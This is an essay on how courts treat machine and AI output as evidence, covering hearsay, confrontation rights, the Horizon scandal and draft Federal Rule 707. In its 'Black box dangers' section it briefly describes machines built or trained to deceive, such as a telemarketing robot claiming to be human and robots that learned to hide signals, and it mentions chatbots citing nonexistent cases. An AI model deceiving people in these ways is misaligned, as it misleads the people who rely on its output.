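Kozinski (2015), in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, considered the satellite image and the marker separately. The image, like any photograph, makes no assertion, but a labelled marker asserts that the thing named is at that spot. If a user had clicked on the map and typed the label, the marker would have been hearsay, like an X labelled "hidden treasure" on a paper map. But Google Earth also places a marker automatically when a user types in coordinates. The trial record did not show which had happened, so the appeal judges typed in the coordinates themselves and got an identical marker. They concluded that the program had placed the original marker, so no person had made the assertion.

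More usefully, their experiment also showed that the marker was where the program would have put it, even if somebody had placed it by hand. It could not show that the agent had recorded the coordinates correctly, but she was in court and could be questioned about that. If the defence had challenged the program's accuracy, prosecutors could have called a Google Earth programmer or somebody who regularly relied on the program.

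### Black box dangers

Roth agrees that machine output is not hearsay, but she disagrees with courts that treat machines as free of the dangers the hearsay rule guards against. She describes three "black box dangers", any of which can lead a jury to a false conclusion.

A machine can be designed to convey falsehoods, which is the counterpart of insincerity in a human witness. Examples include Volkswagen's emissions software and a telemarketing robot programmed to insist that it was a real person. Deception can also arise without any programmer intending it. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it.

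Like a witness's ambiguous statement, a machine's output can mislead people even though the analysis behind it is sound, as when a DNA statistic comes without its margin of sampling error. Machines can also make analytical errors, which correspond to a witness's misperception. After a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck's trailer, the company considered whether the radar had detected the trailer but the software had discounted it, because the designers wanted to prevent needless braking. Old data can cause analytical errors too, as when a police computer reports a warrant that a court has already resolved.

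These dangers matter only when somebody has to rely on a machine's output as true. If Ann emails a friend that John ran the light, the claim is Ann's, and the email software is only a conduit. A magnifying glass is a tool, and so is a machine that copies DNA for an analyst to test. But a jury relies on cameras, thermometers, breath tests and DNA programs as sources. Some machines are partly conduits and partly sources. An automatic transcription service passes on a caller's words but may transcribe a heavy accent incorrectly, so the jury has to rely on both the caller and the software.

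Some defendants have argued that the programmer is the real source of a machine's output, which would make the output hearsay unless the programmer testified. Courts have occasionally agreed that computer output is hearsay, and in 2008 a Delaware court excluded MapQuest driving estimates on that ground. Roth rejects the argument about programmers because designing a machine to observe events is different from observing them. The programmer of a red-light camera never saw the car. Roth compares programmers to the professor who supervised an expert's doctorate. The professor shaped how the expert thinks, but courts do not make the professor testify about the expert's patient.

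This account better explains where the claim comes from, but it may leave a defendant with nobody to cross-examine about the claim itself, because it does not treat the programmer, the operator or the laboratory director as the source.

### Does a chatbot pass on other people's hearsay?

The judges in the Google Earth case did not discuss the source of the border line that the program drew, although the marker helped the prosecution only because it was north of that line. No satellite can photograph a legal boundary, so the line must have depended on information that people supplied. Kozinski mentioned an earlier case in which the same court had treated hand-drawn contour lines on a map as hearsay, but his ruling covered only the photograph and the marker.

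A language model learns mostly from things people have written, so a lawyer could argue that every answer it gives is hearsay from millions of strangers. Whether that is a good objection depends on what someone has asked the model to do.

Suppose a prosecutor offers a chatbot's summary of a police interview to prove what the witness saw. The witness's account is hearsay, just as it would be if an officer repeated it, and putting it through software should not make it admissible. The chatbot mostly relays the account, although it may also have left something out or changed the meaning.

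Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long a bruise usually takes to turn yellow. The answer draws on a lot of medical writing, and cross-examining any one author would achieve little. Courts also allow human experts to rely on what other people have written or told them. But the comparison is limited, because the expert is in court and can explain which studies she trusts and why the patient might be unusual.

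The hearsay objection is most convincing when the question is about a particular event. Suppose a local blogger accused a man of setting fire to a warehouse, and a chatbot trained on the post names him as the arsonist. As with ordinary hearsay, the value of the answer depends on the truthfulness, memory and eyesight of an absent person, in this case the blogger. This is true even if the chatbot has composed a new sentence, so a judge who looked only at the wording would miss it.

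The judge may also be unable to tell whether the name came from one post, ten posts that copied each other, or a guess. The judge has good reason to exclude the answer if the party offering it cannot show that it rests on something better than an absent person's accusation.

Chatbots have something close to memory loss, although Roth wrote in 2017 that machines might be incapable of it. They can attribute a real quotation to the wrong judge, or cite a case that does not exist, because training does not store most texts as exact copies. All four hearsay dangers therefore have a counterpart in a language model.

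Furman reports that the committee on the federal evidence rules considers the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI, because the solution to hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is a sensible reason to look for another safeguard against the AI's errors, but it does not apply to the blogger, whom a lawyer could cross-examine if somebody identified him.

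### Which people must come to court?

The Confrontation Clause applies only in criminal cases, and judges cannot create exceptions to it as freely as they can to the hearsay rule. Until 2004, a judge could admit an absent witness's statement if it seemed reliable enough. In *Crawford v. Washington*, the Supreme Court rejected this test. The Constitution guarantees that reliability will be assessed by cross-examination, so a judge cannot dispense with cross-examination just because the statement looks trustworthy.

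Since *Crawford*, the right to confront witnesses has covered "testimonial hearsay". A statement is testimonial, roughly, if its primary purpose was to establish facts for a later prosecution. Answers to police questions about a past crime usually qualify, while a call for help during an attack does not. Prosecutors can use testimonial hearsay only if the person who made the statement is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

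The Court applied this rule to laboratories in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had used signed certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine, without calling the analysts who signed them. The Court rejected the state's argument that neutral scientific testing deserved a different rule. It said that analysts can make mistakes or manipulate results, and that a defendant might want to ask which tests they ran and whether they had the skill to interpret the results.

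In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who measured a driver's blood alcohol had been put on unpaid leave, and the state sent a colleague to present the report. The Court held that this did not satisfy the driver's right to confront witnesses, because the colleague could not say what the analyst had seen or done, or expose any lies. The colleague also could not tell the jury whether the leave was for misconduct.

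*Williams v. Illinois* (2012) produced no majority opinion. A state analyst testified that the defendant's DNA matched a profile that a private laboratory said it had obtained from a rape victim's swabs. She did not know how the laboratory had produced the profile. Four justices thought she could mention the laboratory's claim to explain her opinion, without offering it as true. The other five disagreed because her opinion had value only if the claim was true. But one of the five, Justice Thomas, considered the laboratory's report too informal to be testimonial, so the conviction stood. Lower courts disagreed about how to apply the decision.

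The Supreme Court settled that argument in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a state laboratory, tested substances that police had seized from a shed, but she later left the laboratory. Three weeks before trial, prosecutors replaced her as a witness with Greggory Longoni, who had no connection with the case. He used Rast's notes to tell the jury about her methods and precautions, then gave what the prosecutor called an "independent opinion" on four items, which matched her conclusion on each.

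Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that when an absent analyst's statements support an expert's opinion only if they are true, the prosecution is offering them as true. If Rast had invented her results, Longoni's opinion would have been worthless. He could have described the laboratory's usual practices, or answered a hypothetical question about what would follow if certain results were correct. The state would then have had to prove the results in some other way.

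Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the Arizona judgment could not stand but thought the majority had badly damaged modern evidence law. Courts had stopped requiring hypothetical questions because they were artificial and confusing. At the trial of President Garfield's assassin, for example, the defence used a single question of more than 200 words to ask a psychiatric witness to assume a string of facts and say whether the man was sane.

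The Court in *Smith* did not decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial. Justice Kagan suggested that some laboratory records may exist mainly for quality control, or as an analyst's reminders to herself. Justice Thomas would instead ask whether a statement is formal enough to resemble an affidavit. Justice Gorsuch doubted that "primary purpose" was the right test and asked whose purpose it meant.

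These cases explain why an analyst must appear in court but her instrument need not. When Rast wrote that she had run a blank sample to check for contamination, she was making an assertion, and she could have been careless or dishonest. A graph from a chromatograph is not a person's assertion. This distinction comes from the law's definitions, so it holds even if an instrument is wrong more often than the analyst who uses it. In practice, a good question may also make an analyst admit that she skipped a step, but learning more from an instrument requires examining or testing it.

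### Can another expert read the printout?

Rast's notes were a person's words. *Smith* did not decide whether an expert may testify to her own conclusion from a machine's raw data when an absent analyst ran the test. Under *Washington* she may. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Otis Drayton, Jr* (2015) followed *Washington* even after *Melendez-Diaz* and *Bullcoming*. But Justice Sotomayor, writing separately in *Bullcoming*, noted that the case did not involve machine data alone, and Roth takes this as a sign that the question is open.

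A week after the *Smith* ruling, New Mexico prosecutors asked a trial judge to let a DNA analyst testify to her own conclusions, according to the New Mexico Court of Appeals' opinion in *State of New Mexico v. Christopher Eric Gabaldon* (2026). She had based those conclusions on machine data from samples that other technicians had prepared.

NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026) describes two ways of reading *Smith*. On the broad reading, a substitute witness can almost never report an absent analyst's test, because the witness has to trust that analyst's notes. On the narrow reading, the Court objected to a witness who had no connection to the case and merely repeated the analyst's findings, so a supervisor who reviewed the work, or an expert who formed a genuinely separate opinion, might still be allowed to testify.

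In 2025 North Carolina's supreme court held in *State v. Lester*, a case about phone records, that data from an automatic process are neither hearsay nor testimonial, and gave a chromatograph's analysis of blood as an example. The state's court of appeals then issued three decisions in May and June 2026 that are hard to reconcile. In one, *Wise*, the court let a supervisor testify about toxicology results because the values came from instruments. In another, *Phillips*, it let a nurse testify from another nurse's photographs that a victim had been strangled, but suggested that drug and DNA tests were different because their accuracy depends on the absent analyst's skill.

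In *Holt*, the expert examined the chromatograph data, did his own calculations and got the same blood-alcohol figure as the absent analyst. The court still ruled that his evidence should not have been admitted. He conceded that he had been unable to check the blood for clots or fermentation, or the vial for leaks. The state's supreme court temporarily stayed the ruling in June 2026.

Massachusetts has taken the broad reading further. Wendlandt (2025), in *Commonwealth v. Elana Gordon*, considered the case of a lawyer accused of passing 61 strips of Suboxone, a controlled drug, to a prisoner by pretending they were legal papers. The analyst who tested a strip had left the laboratory. Her supervisor, Carrie LaBelle, had reviewed the file and the instrument's output before the trial. The court still vacated the conviction, because LaBelle had relayed the analyst's notes and her opinion depended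 on them. Two justices agreed with that result but, according to *SJC curtails substitution of forensic expert witnesses* (2025), thought the majority had gone too far in its treatment of experts who independently review raw machine data. Ankney (2025), in *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause*, describes how Maine's highest court also vacated a conviction after a toxicologist reported tests that others had performed.

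In *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, Sharp (2026) considers *Smith* well reasoned but says it has already raised new confrontation questions. These questions are difficult when a team does the testing, because one person may label a tube, another may prepare the sample and a third may interpret the graph. If all of them must testify, a routine drunk-driving trial could take a laboratory's entire staff away from work for a day.

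An expert can explain the peaks on a chromatogram without knowing who loaded the machine, but she cannot tell from them whether the vial leaked or whether the blood was the defendant's. Under *Smith*, she could say what the graph means assuming the sample was properly prepared, and prosecutors would have to prove that it was. If enough of the sample remains, they could also have her retest it. In the Massachusetts case, the laboratory had tested only one of the 61 strips, so LaBelle could probably have tested another.

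### Is DNA software a witness?

DNA software makes the question harder because the program does some of the interpreting that an analyst would otherwise do. A New York jury convicted John Wakefield of murder partly on results from TrueAllele, one such program. He argued that the program's source code was the true declarant, meaning the source of the statement, and that he could not confront it without seeing the code. An intermediate court rejected this argument in 2019. It held that the program was not a declarant, though it accepted that people and software had produced the result together and did not rule out that an AI system might one day be a declarant.

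New York's highest court also rejected Wakefield's argument in 2022. It held that the source code was not a declarant, and that being able to cross-examine Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, satisfied Wakefield's right to confront witnesses.

*Wakefield* was an easier case than many because Perlin could explain and defend his own assumptions. More often, a laboratory buys a program and sends an analyst who knows how to operate it. She can explain the settings she chose, but perhaps not how the software models drop-out. *Wakefield* is a useful protection if it requires testimony from somebody who understands the program's assumptions. If any trained user can testify instead, the defendant may learn little more than he would from the printout.

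Roth argues that some machines should count as witnesses under the Sixth Amendment. The framers worried about an English practice in which justices of the peace questioned witnesses in private and prosecutors then used the sworn statements at trial. A sincere statement could still reflect what the justice had chosen to ask. The statements also looked official, and the defendant could not question the people who made them.

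Roth sees a similar danger in secret software built for prosecutions, because the state can present a precise and impressive accusation without anybody in court taking responsibility for it. The state can also choose which program to use. In the Hillary case, the prosecution turned to STRmix after TrueAllele had found no support for a match. Justice Liu of California's supreme court, dissenting in a 2012 blood-alcohol case, feared that courts might recreate the old practice "through machines instead of magistrates".

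The text of the Sixth Amendment makes it hard to extend the confrontation right to machines. It refers to "witnesses", and *Crawford* associated testimony with a solemn declaration, but a program does not know that it is accusing anyone. In *Smith*, Gorsuch suggested that "witness" might have a broader meaning, but the definition he quoted still described a *person* who gives evidence. *Crawford* also weakens any argument for confrontation based on a machine's unreliability, because the Court held that the right does not depend on whether evidence is reliable.

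Extending the right to machines could also have absurd results. If a breath-test machine were a witness in the ordinary sense, its results would be inadmissible because nobody can cross-examine it. Roth avoids this by reading confrontation as a right to test a source meaningfully, which might mean access to the program before trial. She has some support from *Maryland v. Craig*, in which the Supreme Court let child witnesses testify by closed-circuit television and described rigorous testing of the evidence as the right's central concern. But she concedes that *Crawford* may have rejected that view.

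Two of Niemeyer's reasons for holding that the chromatograph's output was not testimonial are also weak. The first was that the output described the present condition of the blood, not a past event. But a certificate that a powder is cocaine also describes its present condition, and the Supreme Court called such certificates testimonial two years later. The second was that the machine could not distinguish blood drawn for medical treatment from blood drawn for a prosecution. This is true of a hospital instrument, but police buy breath-test machines to produce evidence against drivers.

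Treating a machine as a witness would add little when it only takes a reading. A defendant who doubts a blood test needs to see the calibration records and question the person who handled the tube. The case for a right to confront is much stronger when software replaces a human expert's opinion. If a geneticist had interpreted the fingernail sample in the Hillary case by hand, the defence could have asked her why she ignored the small peaks. A prosecutor should not be able to avoid that question by giving the same task to a program. Courts could protect the defendant without calling the program a witness if they required a human witness who can explain and defend the program's contestable judgments.

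### Computers in English courts

The law in England and Wales also limits hearsay to people's statements. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party using the output must prove that the information was accurate. In a case like Washington's, this would include the dilution factor a technician entered. But courts initially presume that the machine itself was working properly.

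From the mid-1980s, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone offering a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, considered this requirement unsatisfactory, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since then, the party relying on a computer has had to prove that it worked only if the other side produces some evidence of a fault.

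The Post Office scandal showed how badly this can go wrong. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought many of those cases.

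In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate the system properly or disclose its problems. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more.

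A sub-postmaster could see that the total was wrong but not why. Sub-postmasters had to produce evidence of a fault, but they were the least able to find it because the records that might have revealed a bug belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. The presumption was only part of the problem, since prosecutors who conceal known faults can mislead a court under almost any rule. Under the old law, someone might simply have signed a certificate saying that Horizon was working.

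A shortfall also looks like a simple reading, since it is one sum subtracted from another. No competent accountant would have defended a bug as a reasonable choice. The sub-postmasters' cases therefore depended on whether a known, tested process connected Horizon's figure to the money, not on a machine's opinion. The presumption allowed courts to assume that such a process did.

In a consultation from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested leaving routine material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings outside any reform. This would spare prosecutors from proving that every phone works, but it requires distinguishing routine devices from complex software, which the American drafters failed to do when they exempted "simple scientific instruments" from draft Rule 707. Parliament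 could instead bar organisations from relying on the presumption until they disclose the system's error records, which would have given Horizon's defendants a starting point for finding faults.

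## What must an AI output show to be admitted as expert evidence?

English judges start by presuming that a computer worked properly. In American courts, by contrast, a party offering expert opinion must first satisfy the judge that it is reliable enough for a jury to hear. American judges have applied this test to AI when a human expert relied on it. It is less clear that they must apply it when no expert testifies, and a federal committee has worked on that problem since 2023.

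### One X-ray, three tests

Suppose a six-year-old girl falls from a swing. A hospital doctor looks at an X-ray of her wrist, sees no fracture and sends her home. The bone heals badly, and her parents sue. Their lawyer runs the X-ray through an AI program, which circles a spot on the bone and prints "fracture, 92%".

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). A man accused of murder wanted the jury to hear the result of an early lie detector test. The result was an opinion about his honesty, inferred from changes in his blood pressure readings. The court excluded the result because the technique had not gained general acceptance among scientists in its field. Some states, including New York and Washington, still use this test.

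Under *Frye*, the parents would need evidence that radiologists generally accept such programs. The outcome could depend on how the judge describes the technique, because radiologists might accept the program as a prompt to look again at an X-ray but not as a substitute for a diagnosis. The test also delays the admission of good new methods, since a program may be excellent before most radiologists have tried it.

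In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader test. They may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. The law firm BLB&G (2026) recommends that lawyers offering AI evidence use these factors as a guide. The parents would look for studies that compared the program's answers with fractures confirmed by later scans. They would also have to show which version they used and that they followed the maker's instructions.

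Since 2023, the text of Rule 702 has stated that a party offering an expert's opinion must show that it more likely than not meets each of the rule's requirements before a federal judge can admit it. The opinion must help the jury. In a malpractice case over a missed wrist fracture, an AI program's answer might not help much, because the jury has to decide whether a competent doctor would have seen the fracture, and the program may detect cracks that no doctor would notice. The opinion must also rest on sufficient facts or data, and the program's answer might not if the lawyer gave it only one of the three views the hospital took.

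The remaining requirements are reliable methods and their reliable application to the case. Validation studies could show that the methods are reliable. But if the developers tested the program only on adults, the studies would only weakly support a result about a child, whose growth plates can look like fractures.

### How judges have used the tests

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police found a pistol in a chest in the house of Gissantaner, a convicted felon. The chest belonged to his housemate, so prosecutors relied on DNA from the gun, which was a mixture from three people. The program STRmix attributed 7% of the mixture to Gissantaner and calculated that the mixture was 49 million times more probable if he had contributed to it. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed after applying the *Daubert* factors.

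The appeals court noted that more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered STRmix. In one large test, the program gave just under 1% of known non-contributors a ratio that pointed towards inclusion, and most of those ratios were low. That is useful evidence about the program in general, but Gissantaner's 7% share was well below the 20% minimum for which PCAST had found published support. The court thought that flaws in applying a sound method usually affect how much weight a jury gives the result, not whether the jury hears it. Furman explains that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 responded partly to judges who had left too many such questions to juries. A judge today would have more reason to ask for tests on contributors with shares as small as Gissantaner's.

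A Washington court applied *Frye* in *State v. Puloka* (2024). Joshua Puloka, charged with killing three people outside a bar, said he had fired in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that they had enhanced with a commercial AI program. The judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. The program had added pixels by predicting what a sharper picture would look like, and a jury could easily have mistaken them for part of the original recording.

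At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in 2021, the defence raised a similar objection when a prosecutor wanted to enlarge a video on an iPad. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites both cases as evidence that courts are improvising without a uniform standard. Ordinary enlargement may also fill in pixels, though by a simpler calculation. A judge therefore needs to know what the software did before deciding how to treat the picture.

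In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of the trust's losses. According to an account reproduced in the 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts federal evidence rules, the expert could not recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The judge then asked Copilot on three computers what $250,000 invested in a named fund would have been worth after about 16 years. The answers ranged from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000.

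That difference of about 0.3% would rarely change the outcome of a lawsuit. The missing prompt mattered more, because without it nobody could repeat or correct the expert's work. He could also have found the correct answer with a spreadsheet and the fund's published returns. When the judge asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it recommended that experts verify them. The advice was sensible, but it was poor evidence of reliability because a chatbot's description of its own reliability also needs checking. The judge found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, and ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it so that the court can hold a *Frye* hearing.

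The same agenda book describes *Jackson v. NuVasive*, in which a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages expert's evidence in March 2025. The expert had used two commercial tools to value eight patents. He could not explain how one, Derwent, calculated its "Combined Patent Impact" score. He understood the other, IPlytics, but gave its factors equal weight without connecting them to a patent's value. One factor was the number of inventors, which the judge considered a dubious guide to value. Disclosing Derwent's method might have solved the first problem, but the equal weights were a contestable judgment that the expert had to defend however transparent IPlytics was.

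### When the witness only pressed the button

In each of these cases, a human witness used or explained the software. Rule 702 applies to "a witness who is qualified as an expert", so a party might try to avoid its requirements by leaving the expert out. A police technician could testify that she entered a photograph and the program returned the defendant's name. Under Rule 902(13), a party can sometimes replace even that witness with a written certificate about how the machine produced the record.

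The party would still have to authenticate the output, usually under Rule 901(b)(9), by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the process accurate, so a judge who doubts it may still have to let the jury decide. Rule 702 is stricter because the party has to persuade the judge. The parents in the X-ray case might therefore face an easier test if they did not hire a radiologist.

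Rule 707 was meant to remove that advantage. AI output that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness presented it would have to meet the same requirements without a witness. The committee decided against amending Rule 702, partly because it had just changed that rule in 2023.

The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, used *Jackson* and *Weber* to argue for keeping the two standards the same. If an expert must prove that an AI tool is reliable before relying on it, a party without an expert should have to prove it too. Written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing included the objection that Rule 702 uses "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses", which judges would have to translate for machines. But judges had little difficulty translating it in *Jackson*, and a separate standard for machines would require them to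 apply two tests whenever an expert used AI.

The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried has proposed abolishing Rule 901(b)(9), and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* assesses that proposal using federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. The committee's draft would keep the rule, but satisfying it would not be enough to admit expert-like output. Output that satisfied Rule 702 or 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9). Keeping the rule seems better than abolishing it, because a party offering an ordinary thermometer reading needs a simple way to show that the thermometer worked.

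### Thermometers, maps and phones

The committee published its first draft in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026 after reading the public's comments.

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | Products of artificial intelligence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave them |
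| Standard | Rule 702's requirements, by cross-reference | The same requirements, written out |
| Expert | Not required by the text | Ordinarily required to show the judge that the output is reliable |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the accompanying note | Required |
| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts open to judicial notice |

The exemption for instruments was vague, as critics had said. Law360 quoted it with the word "basic" in place of "simple", which was no clearer. The exemption was also largely unnecessary, because Rule 707 would apply only to output that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. Anyone can testify that a thermometer showed 21 °C, so Rule 707 would not cover that reading.

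Asking whether a human would need expertise to say the same thing also leaves some hard cases, because the draft does not specify which human a judge should imagine. When a program identifies a defendant in security footage, the better comparison is with an examiner who has never met him and measures his features. But a prosecutor could compare the program to someone who knows the defendant, and courts often let such people identify him without being experts.

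The redraft's exemption applies to facts instead of devices. A judge can take "judicial notice" of a fact, accepting it without further proof, if nobody could reasonably dispute it. Capra's example was the distance between two places on Google Maps, which courts already accept in this way. At the May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect accepted technologies reliably. Roth replied that courts would gradually agree on which technologies qualify.

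The new exemption at least allows for the fact that one program can produce both readings and opinions. Anyone can check the distance Google Maps gives between two addresses against another map. But if a suspect's alibi depends on how long the drive would have taken on a wet Friday evening, the program has to estimate the traffic, and a critic can reasonably dispute its estimate. An exemption for Google Maps as a whole would cover both the distance and the driving time.

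Replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" excluded faxes and emails but left it unclear which other systems the redraft covers. It uses a definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A smart thermostat seems to qualify, since it decides when to heat a room. DNA software may not, because a likelihood ratio is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. If a court read the definition that way, the redraft would exclude one of the outputs that most need an expert. Shapiro also pointed out that many tools combine AI with other technology.

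Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, suggested a more useful distinction at the same meeting. Police use Cellebrite's tools to copy the contents of phones. Owens said that an exact copy may need no expert, but that a party should have to satisfy Rule 702 if an AI tool then searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships. Roth agreed, and gave the example of software that identifies a phone owner's key contacts. A "key contact" might be the person the owner called most often or the one he called just before the crime, and someone has to choose which definition to use. Owens's distinction depends on what the software did in each case, so it would still work if Cellebrite added AI to its copying tool.

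### What a judge would check

According to a note accompanying the redraft, a judge would usually examine whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce its output. The judge would also usually consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system, whether they and the opposing party can get access to it, for example through a research licence, and whether the opposing party has received the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose.

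This list is more useful for AI than the *Daubert* factors alone. By asking about training data, a judge could discover that an X-ray program trained on adults was unsuitable for a child, and asking about records would have revealed the missing prompt in *Weber*. But most of the list concerns accuracy. A reoffending score could do well on every item even if nobody had defended the decision to predict rearrest instead of reconviction. A judge would have to raise that issue under the general requirement that the output help the jury.

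The note is stricter about systems whose results nobody can explain. In most cases, the judge should find that the party has not shown that the method is reliable. The drafters compare such systems with experts who rely mainly on experience. Under the committee's 2000 guidance, those experts must explain how their experience led to the conclusion, why that experience is enough to support it, and how they applied it to the facts.

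This comparison can also support admitting some opaque systems. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which extended the judge's screening duty to all experts, the Supreme Court mentioned a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. She may be unable to explain how she recognises jasmine, but others can test her with unlabelled bottles and count her mistakes. An X-ray program can be tested the same way, using films of wrists that later scans showed to be broken or sound. The committee's note leaves room for such proof. Some questions have no known answers to test against, such as which of several delays mattered most to a patient's injury. A judge should exclude an unexplained answer to such a question because testing can't support it.

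The drafters misleadingly attribute the problem to machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves. Developers usually train a model and then freeze its numerical weights before releasing it. Test results for a frozen version therefore remain relevant to that version in court, while a system that kept rewriting itself would need constant retesting.

The agenda book quotes Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, who argue that an explanation must reasonably represent what the system did, make sense to the person receiving it, and contain enough detail to justify the output. A chatbot's written reasons can easily seem clear and detailed without meeting the first condition. Capra also suggested that the committee consider an "explainable-enough" standard from Fénix and Starling Lab, two organisations that work on digital evidence. They accept that complete transparency is often impossible,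 but would require a record of the tools used and a method that others can reproduce as far as possible.

### Does an expert have to come to court?

Capra gave the committee three versions of the redraft. One always required an expert to satisfy the judge. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires an expert for the judge but allows other proof, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances.

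Under the preferred version, jurors might still see AI output without hearing from anyone who can explain it. The expert might speak only to the judge before the trial, and Roth understood the wording to allow a written statement. The opposing party could then challenge the output with reports, its own expert or examples of inconsistent answers. Because that party could not cross-examine the system, the note advises judges to consider telling jurors that machines make mistakes and not to assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

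Warning jurors that machines err may be adequate for a program that identifies broken wrists, if good studies show how often it is wrong. It is inadequate for a DNA ratio that depends on a disputed threshold, because the warning would not tell jurors what the threshold was or how another setting would change the result. Requiring an expert at trial would address that problem, but a parent suing a hospital may be unable to afford one, while the hospital probably employs several. A judge could balance these concerns better by requiring a live expert only when the output depends on judgments that the other side has good reason to dispute.

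### Why the rule has stalled

According to Proskauer, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it subject to changes, and 27 opposed it.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government, shared the drafters' aim but opposed their method. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The first draft did seem to let parties get AI evidence admitted without an expert. But Roth noted that under existing law a judge can already admit a program's analysis through a lay witness, without any Rule 702 scrutiny. Rule 707 would make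 that harder, although it might also alert some lawyers to the option.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Shapiro said that the Department of Justice had not seen it arise in court, and that judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. Owens said that federal defenders were seeing AI evidence without experts, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that this was happening, especially in criminal cases. The Department has an interest in this argument because its prosecutors would often offer the evidence, and defenders have an interest in making it harder to admit.

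If a defence lawyer fails to object to a face match, or the defendant pleads guilty after seeing it, no judge will write an opinion about it, so a shortage of published rulings does not settle whether a rule is needed. Adopting one early also seems likely to do little harm. It would apply only when a party offers AI output without an expert, so it would rarely matter if parties rarely did that. The stronger reason for delay is that a poor definition of what the rule covers could force parties to hire experts for routine evidence.

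In May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to keep studying the redraft and to consult technologists and practising lawyers in the autumn. Rule 707 therefore went to its parent committee's June meeting for information, not approval. Bloomberg Law calculated that any version would take more than three years from then to take effect. Before the autumn meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice published *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which treated the need for any rule as an open question.

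The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are AI fabrications passed off as genuine. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would require a party alleging a deepfake to produce some evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee had little experience to draw on, since only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge.

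Deepfakes raise a different problem from the one Rule 707 addresses, because a party offering a fake recording hides AI's role rather than relying on it openly, as a party offering an AI diagnosis does. Both drafts now face similar resistance. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about burdens on lawyers, slow rule-making and the definition of AI. PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* reports that the parent committee next meets on January 5, 2027. Until a rule passes, federal judges who want an expert to explain AI output will have to rely on their existing powers.

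### Ontario and the missing prompt

Canadian law also expects a person to take responsibility for an expert opinion. Under *R. v. Mohan* (1994), the opinion must be relevant, necessary and given by a properly qualified expert. A program cannot meet that last requirement by itself, so a party with no expert might argue, as in the United States, that the program's output is not expert opinion.

Ontario's draft civil rules would have a judge decide whether a party must disclose its prompts, while the American redraft covers prompts only through general questions about inputs and records. With a language model, the prompt is part of the method, and a loaded prompt can slant the answer, as in Lauwers's example.

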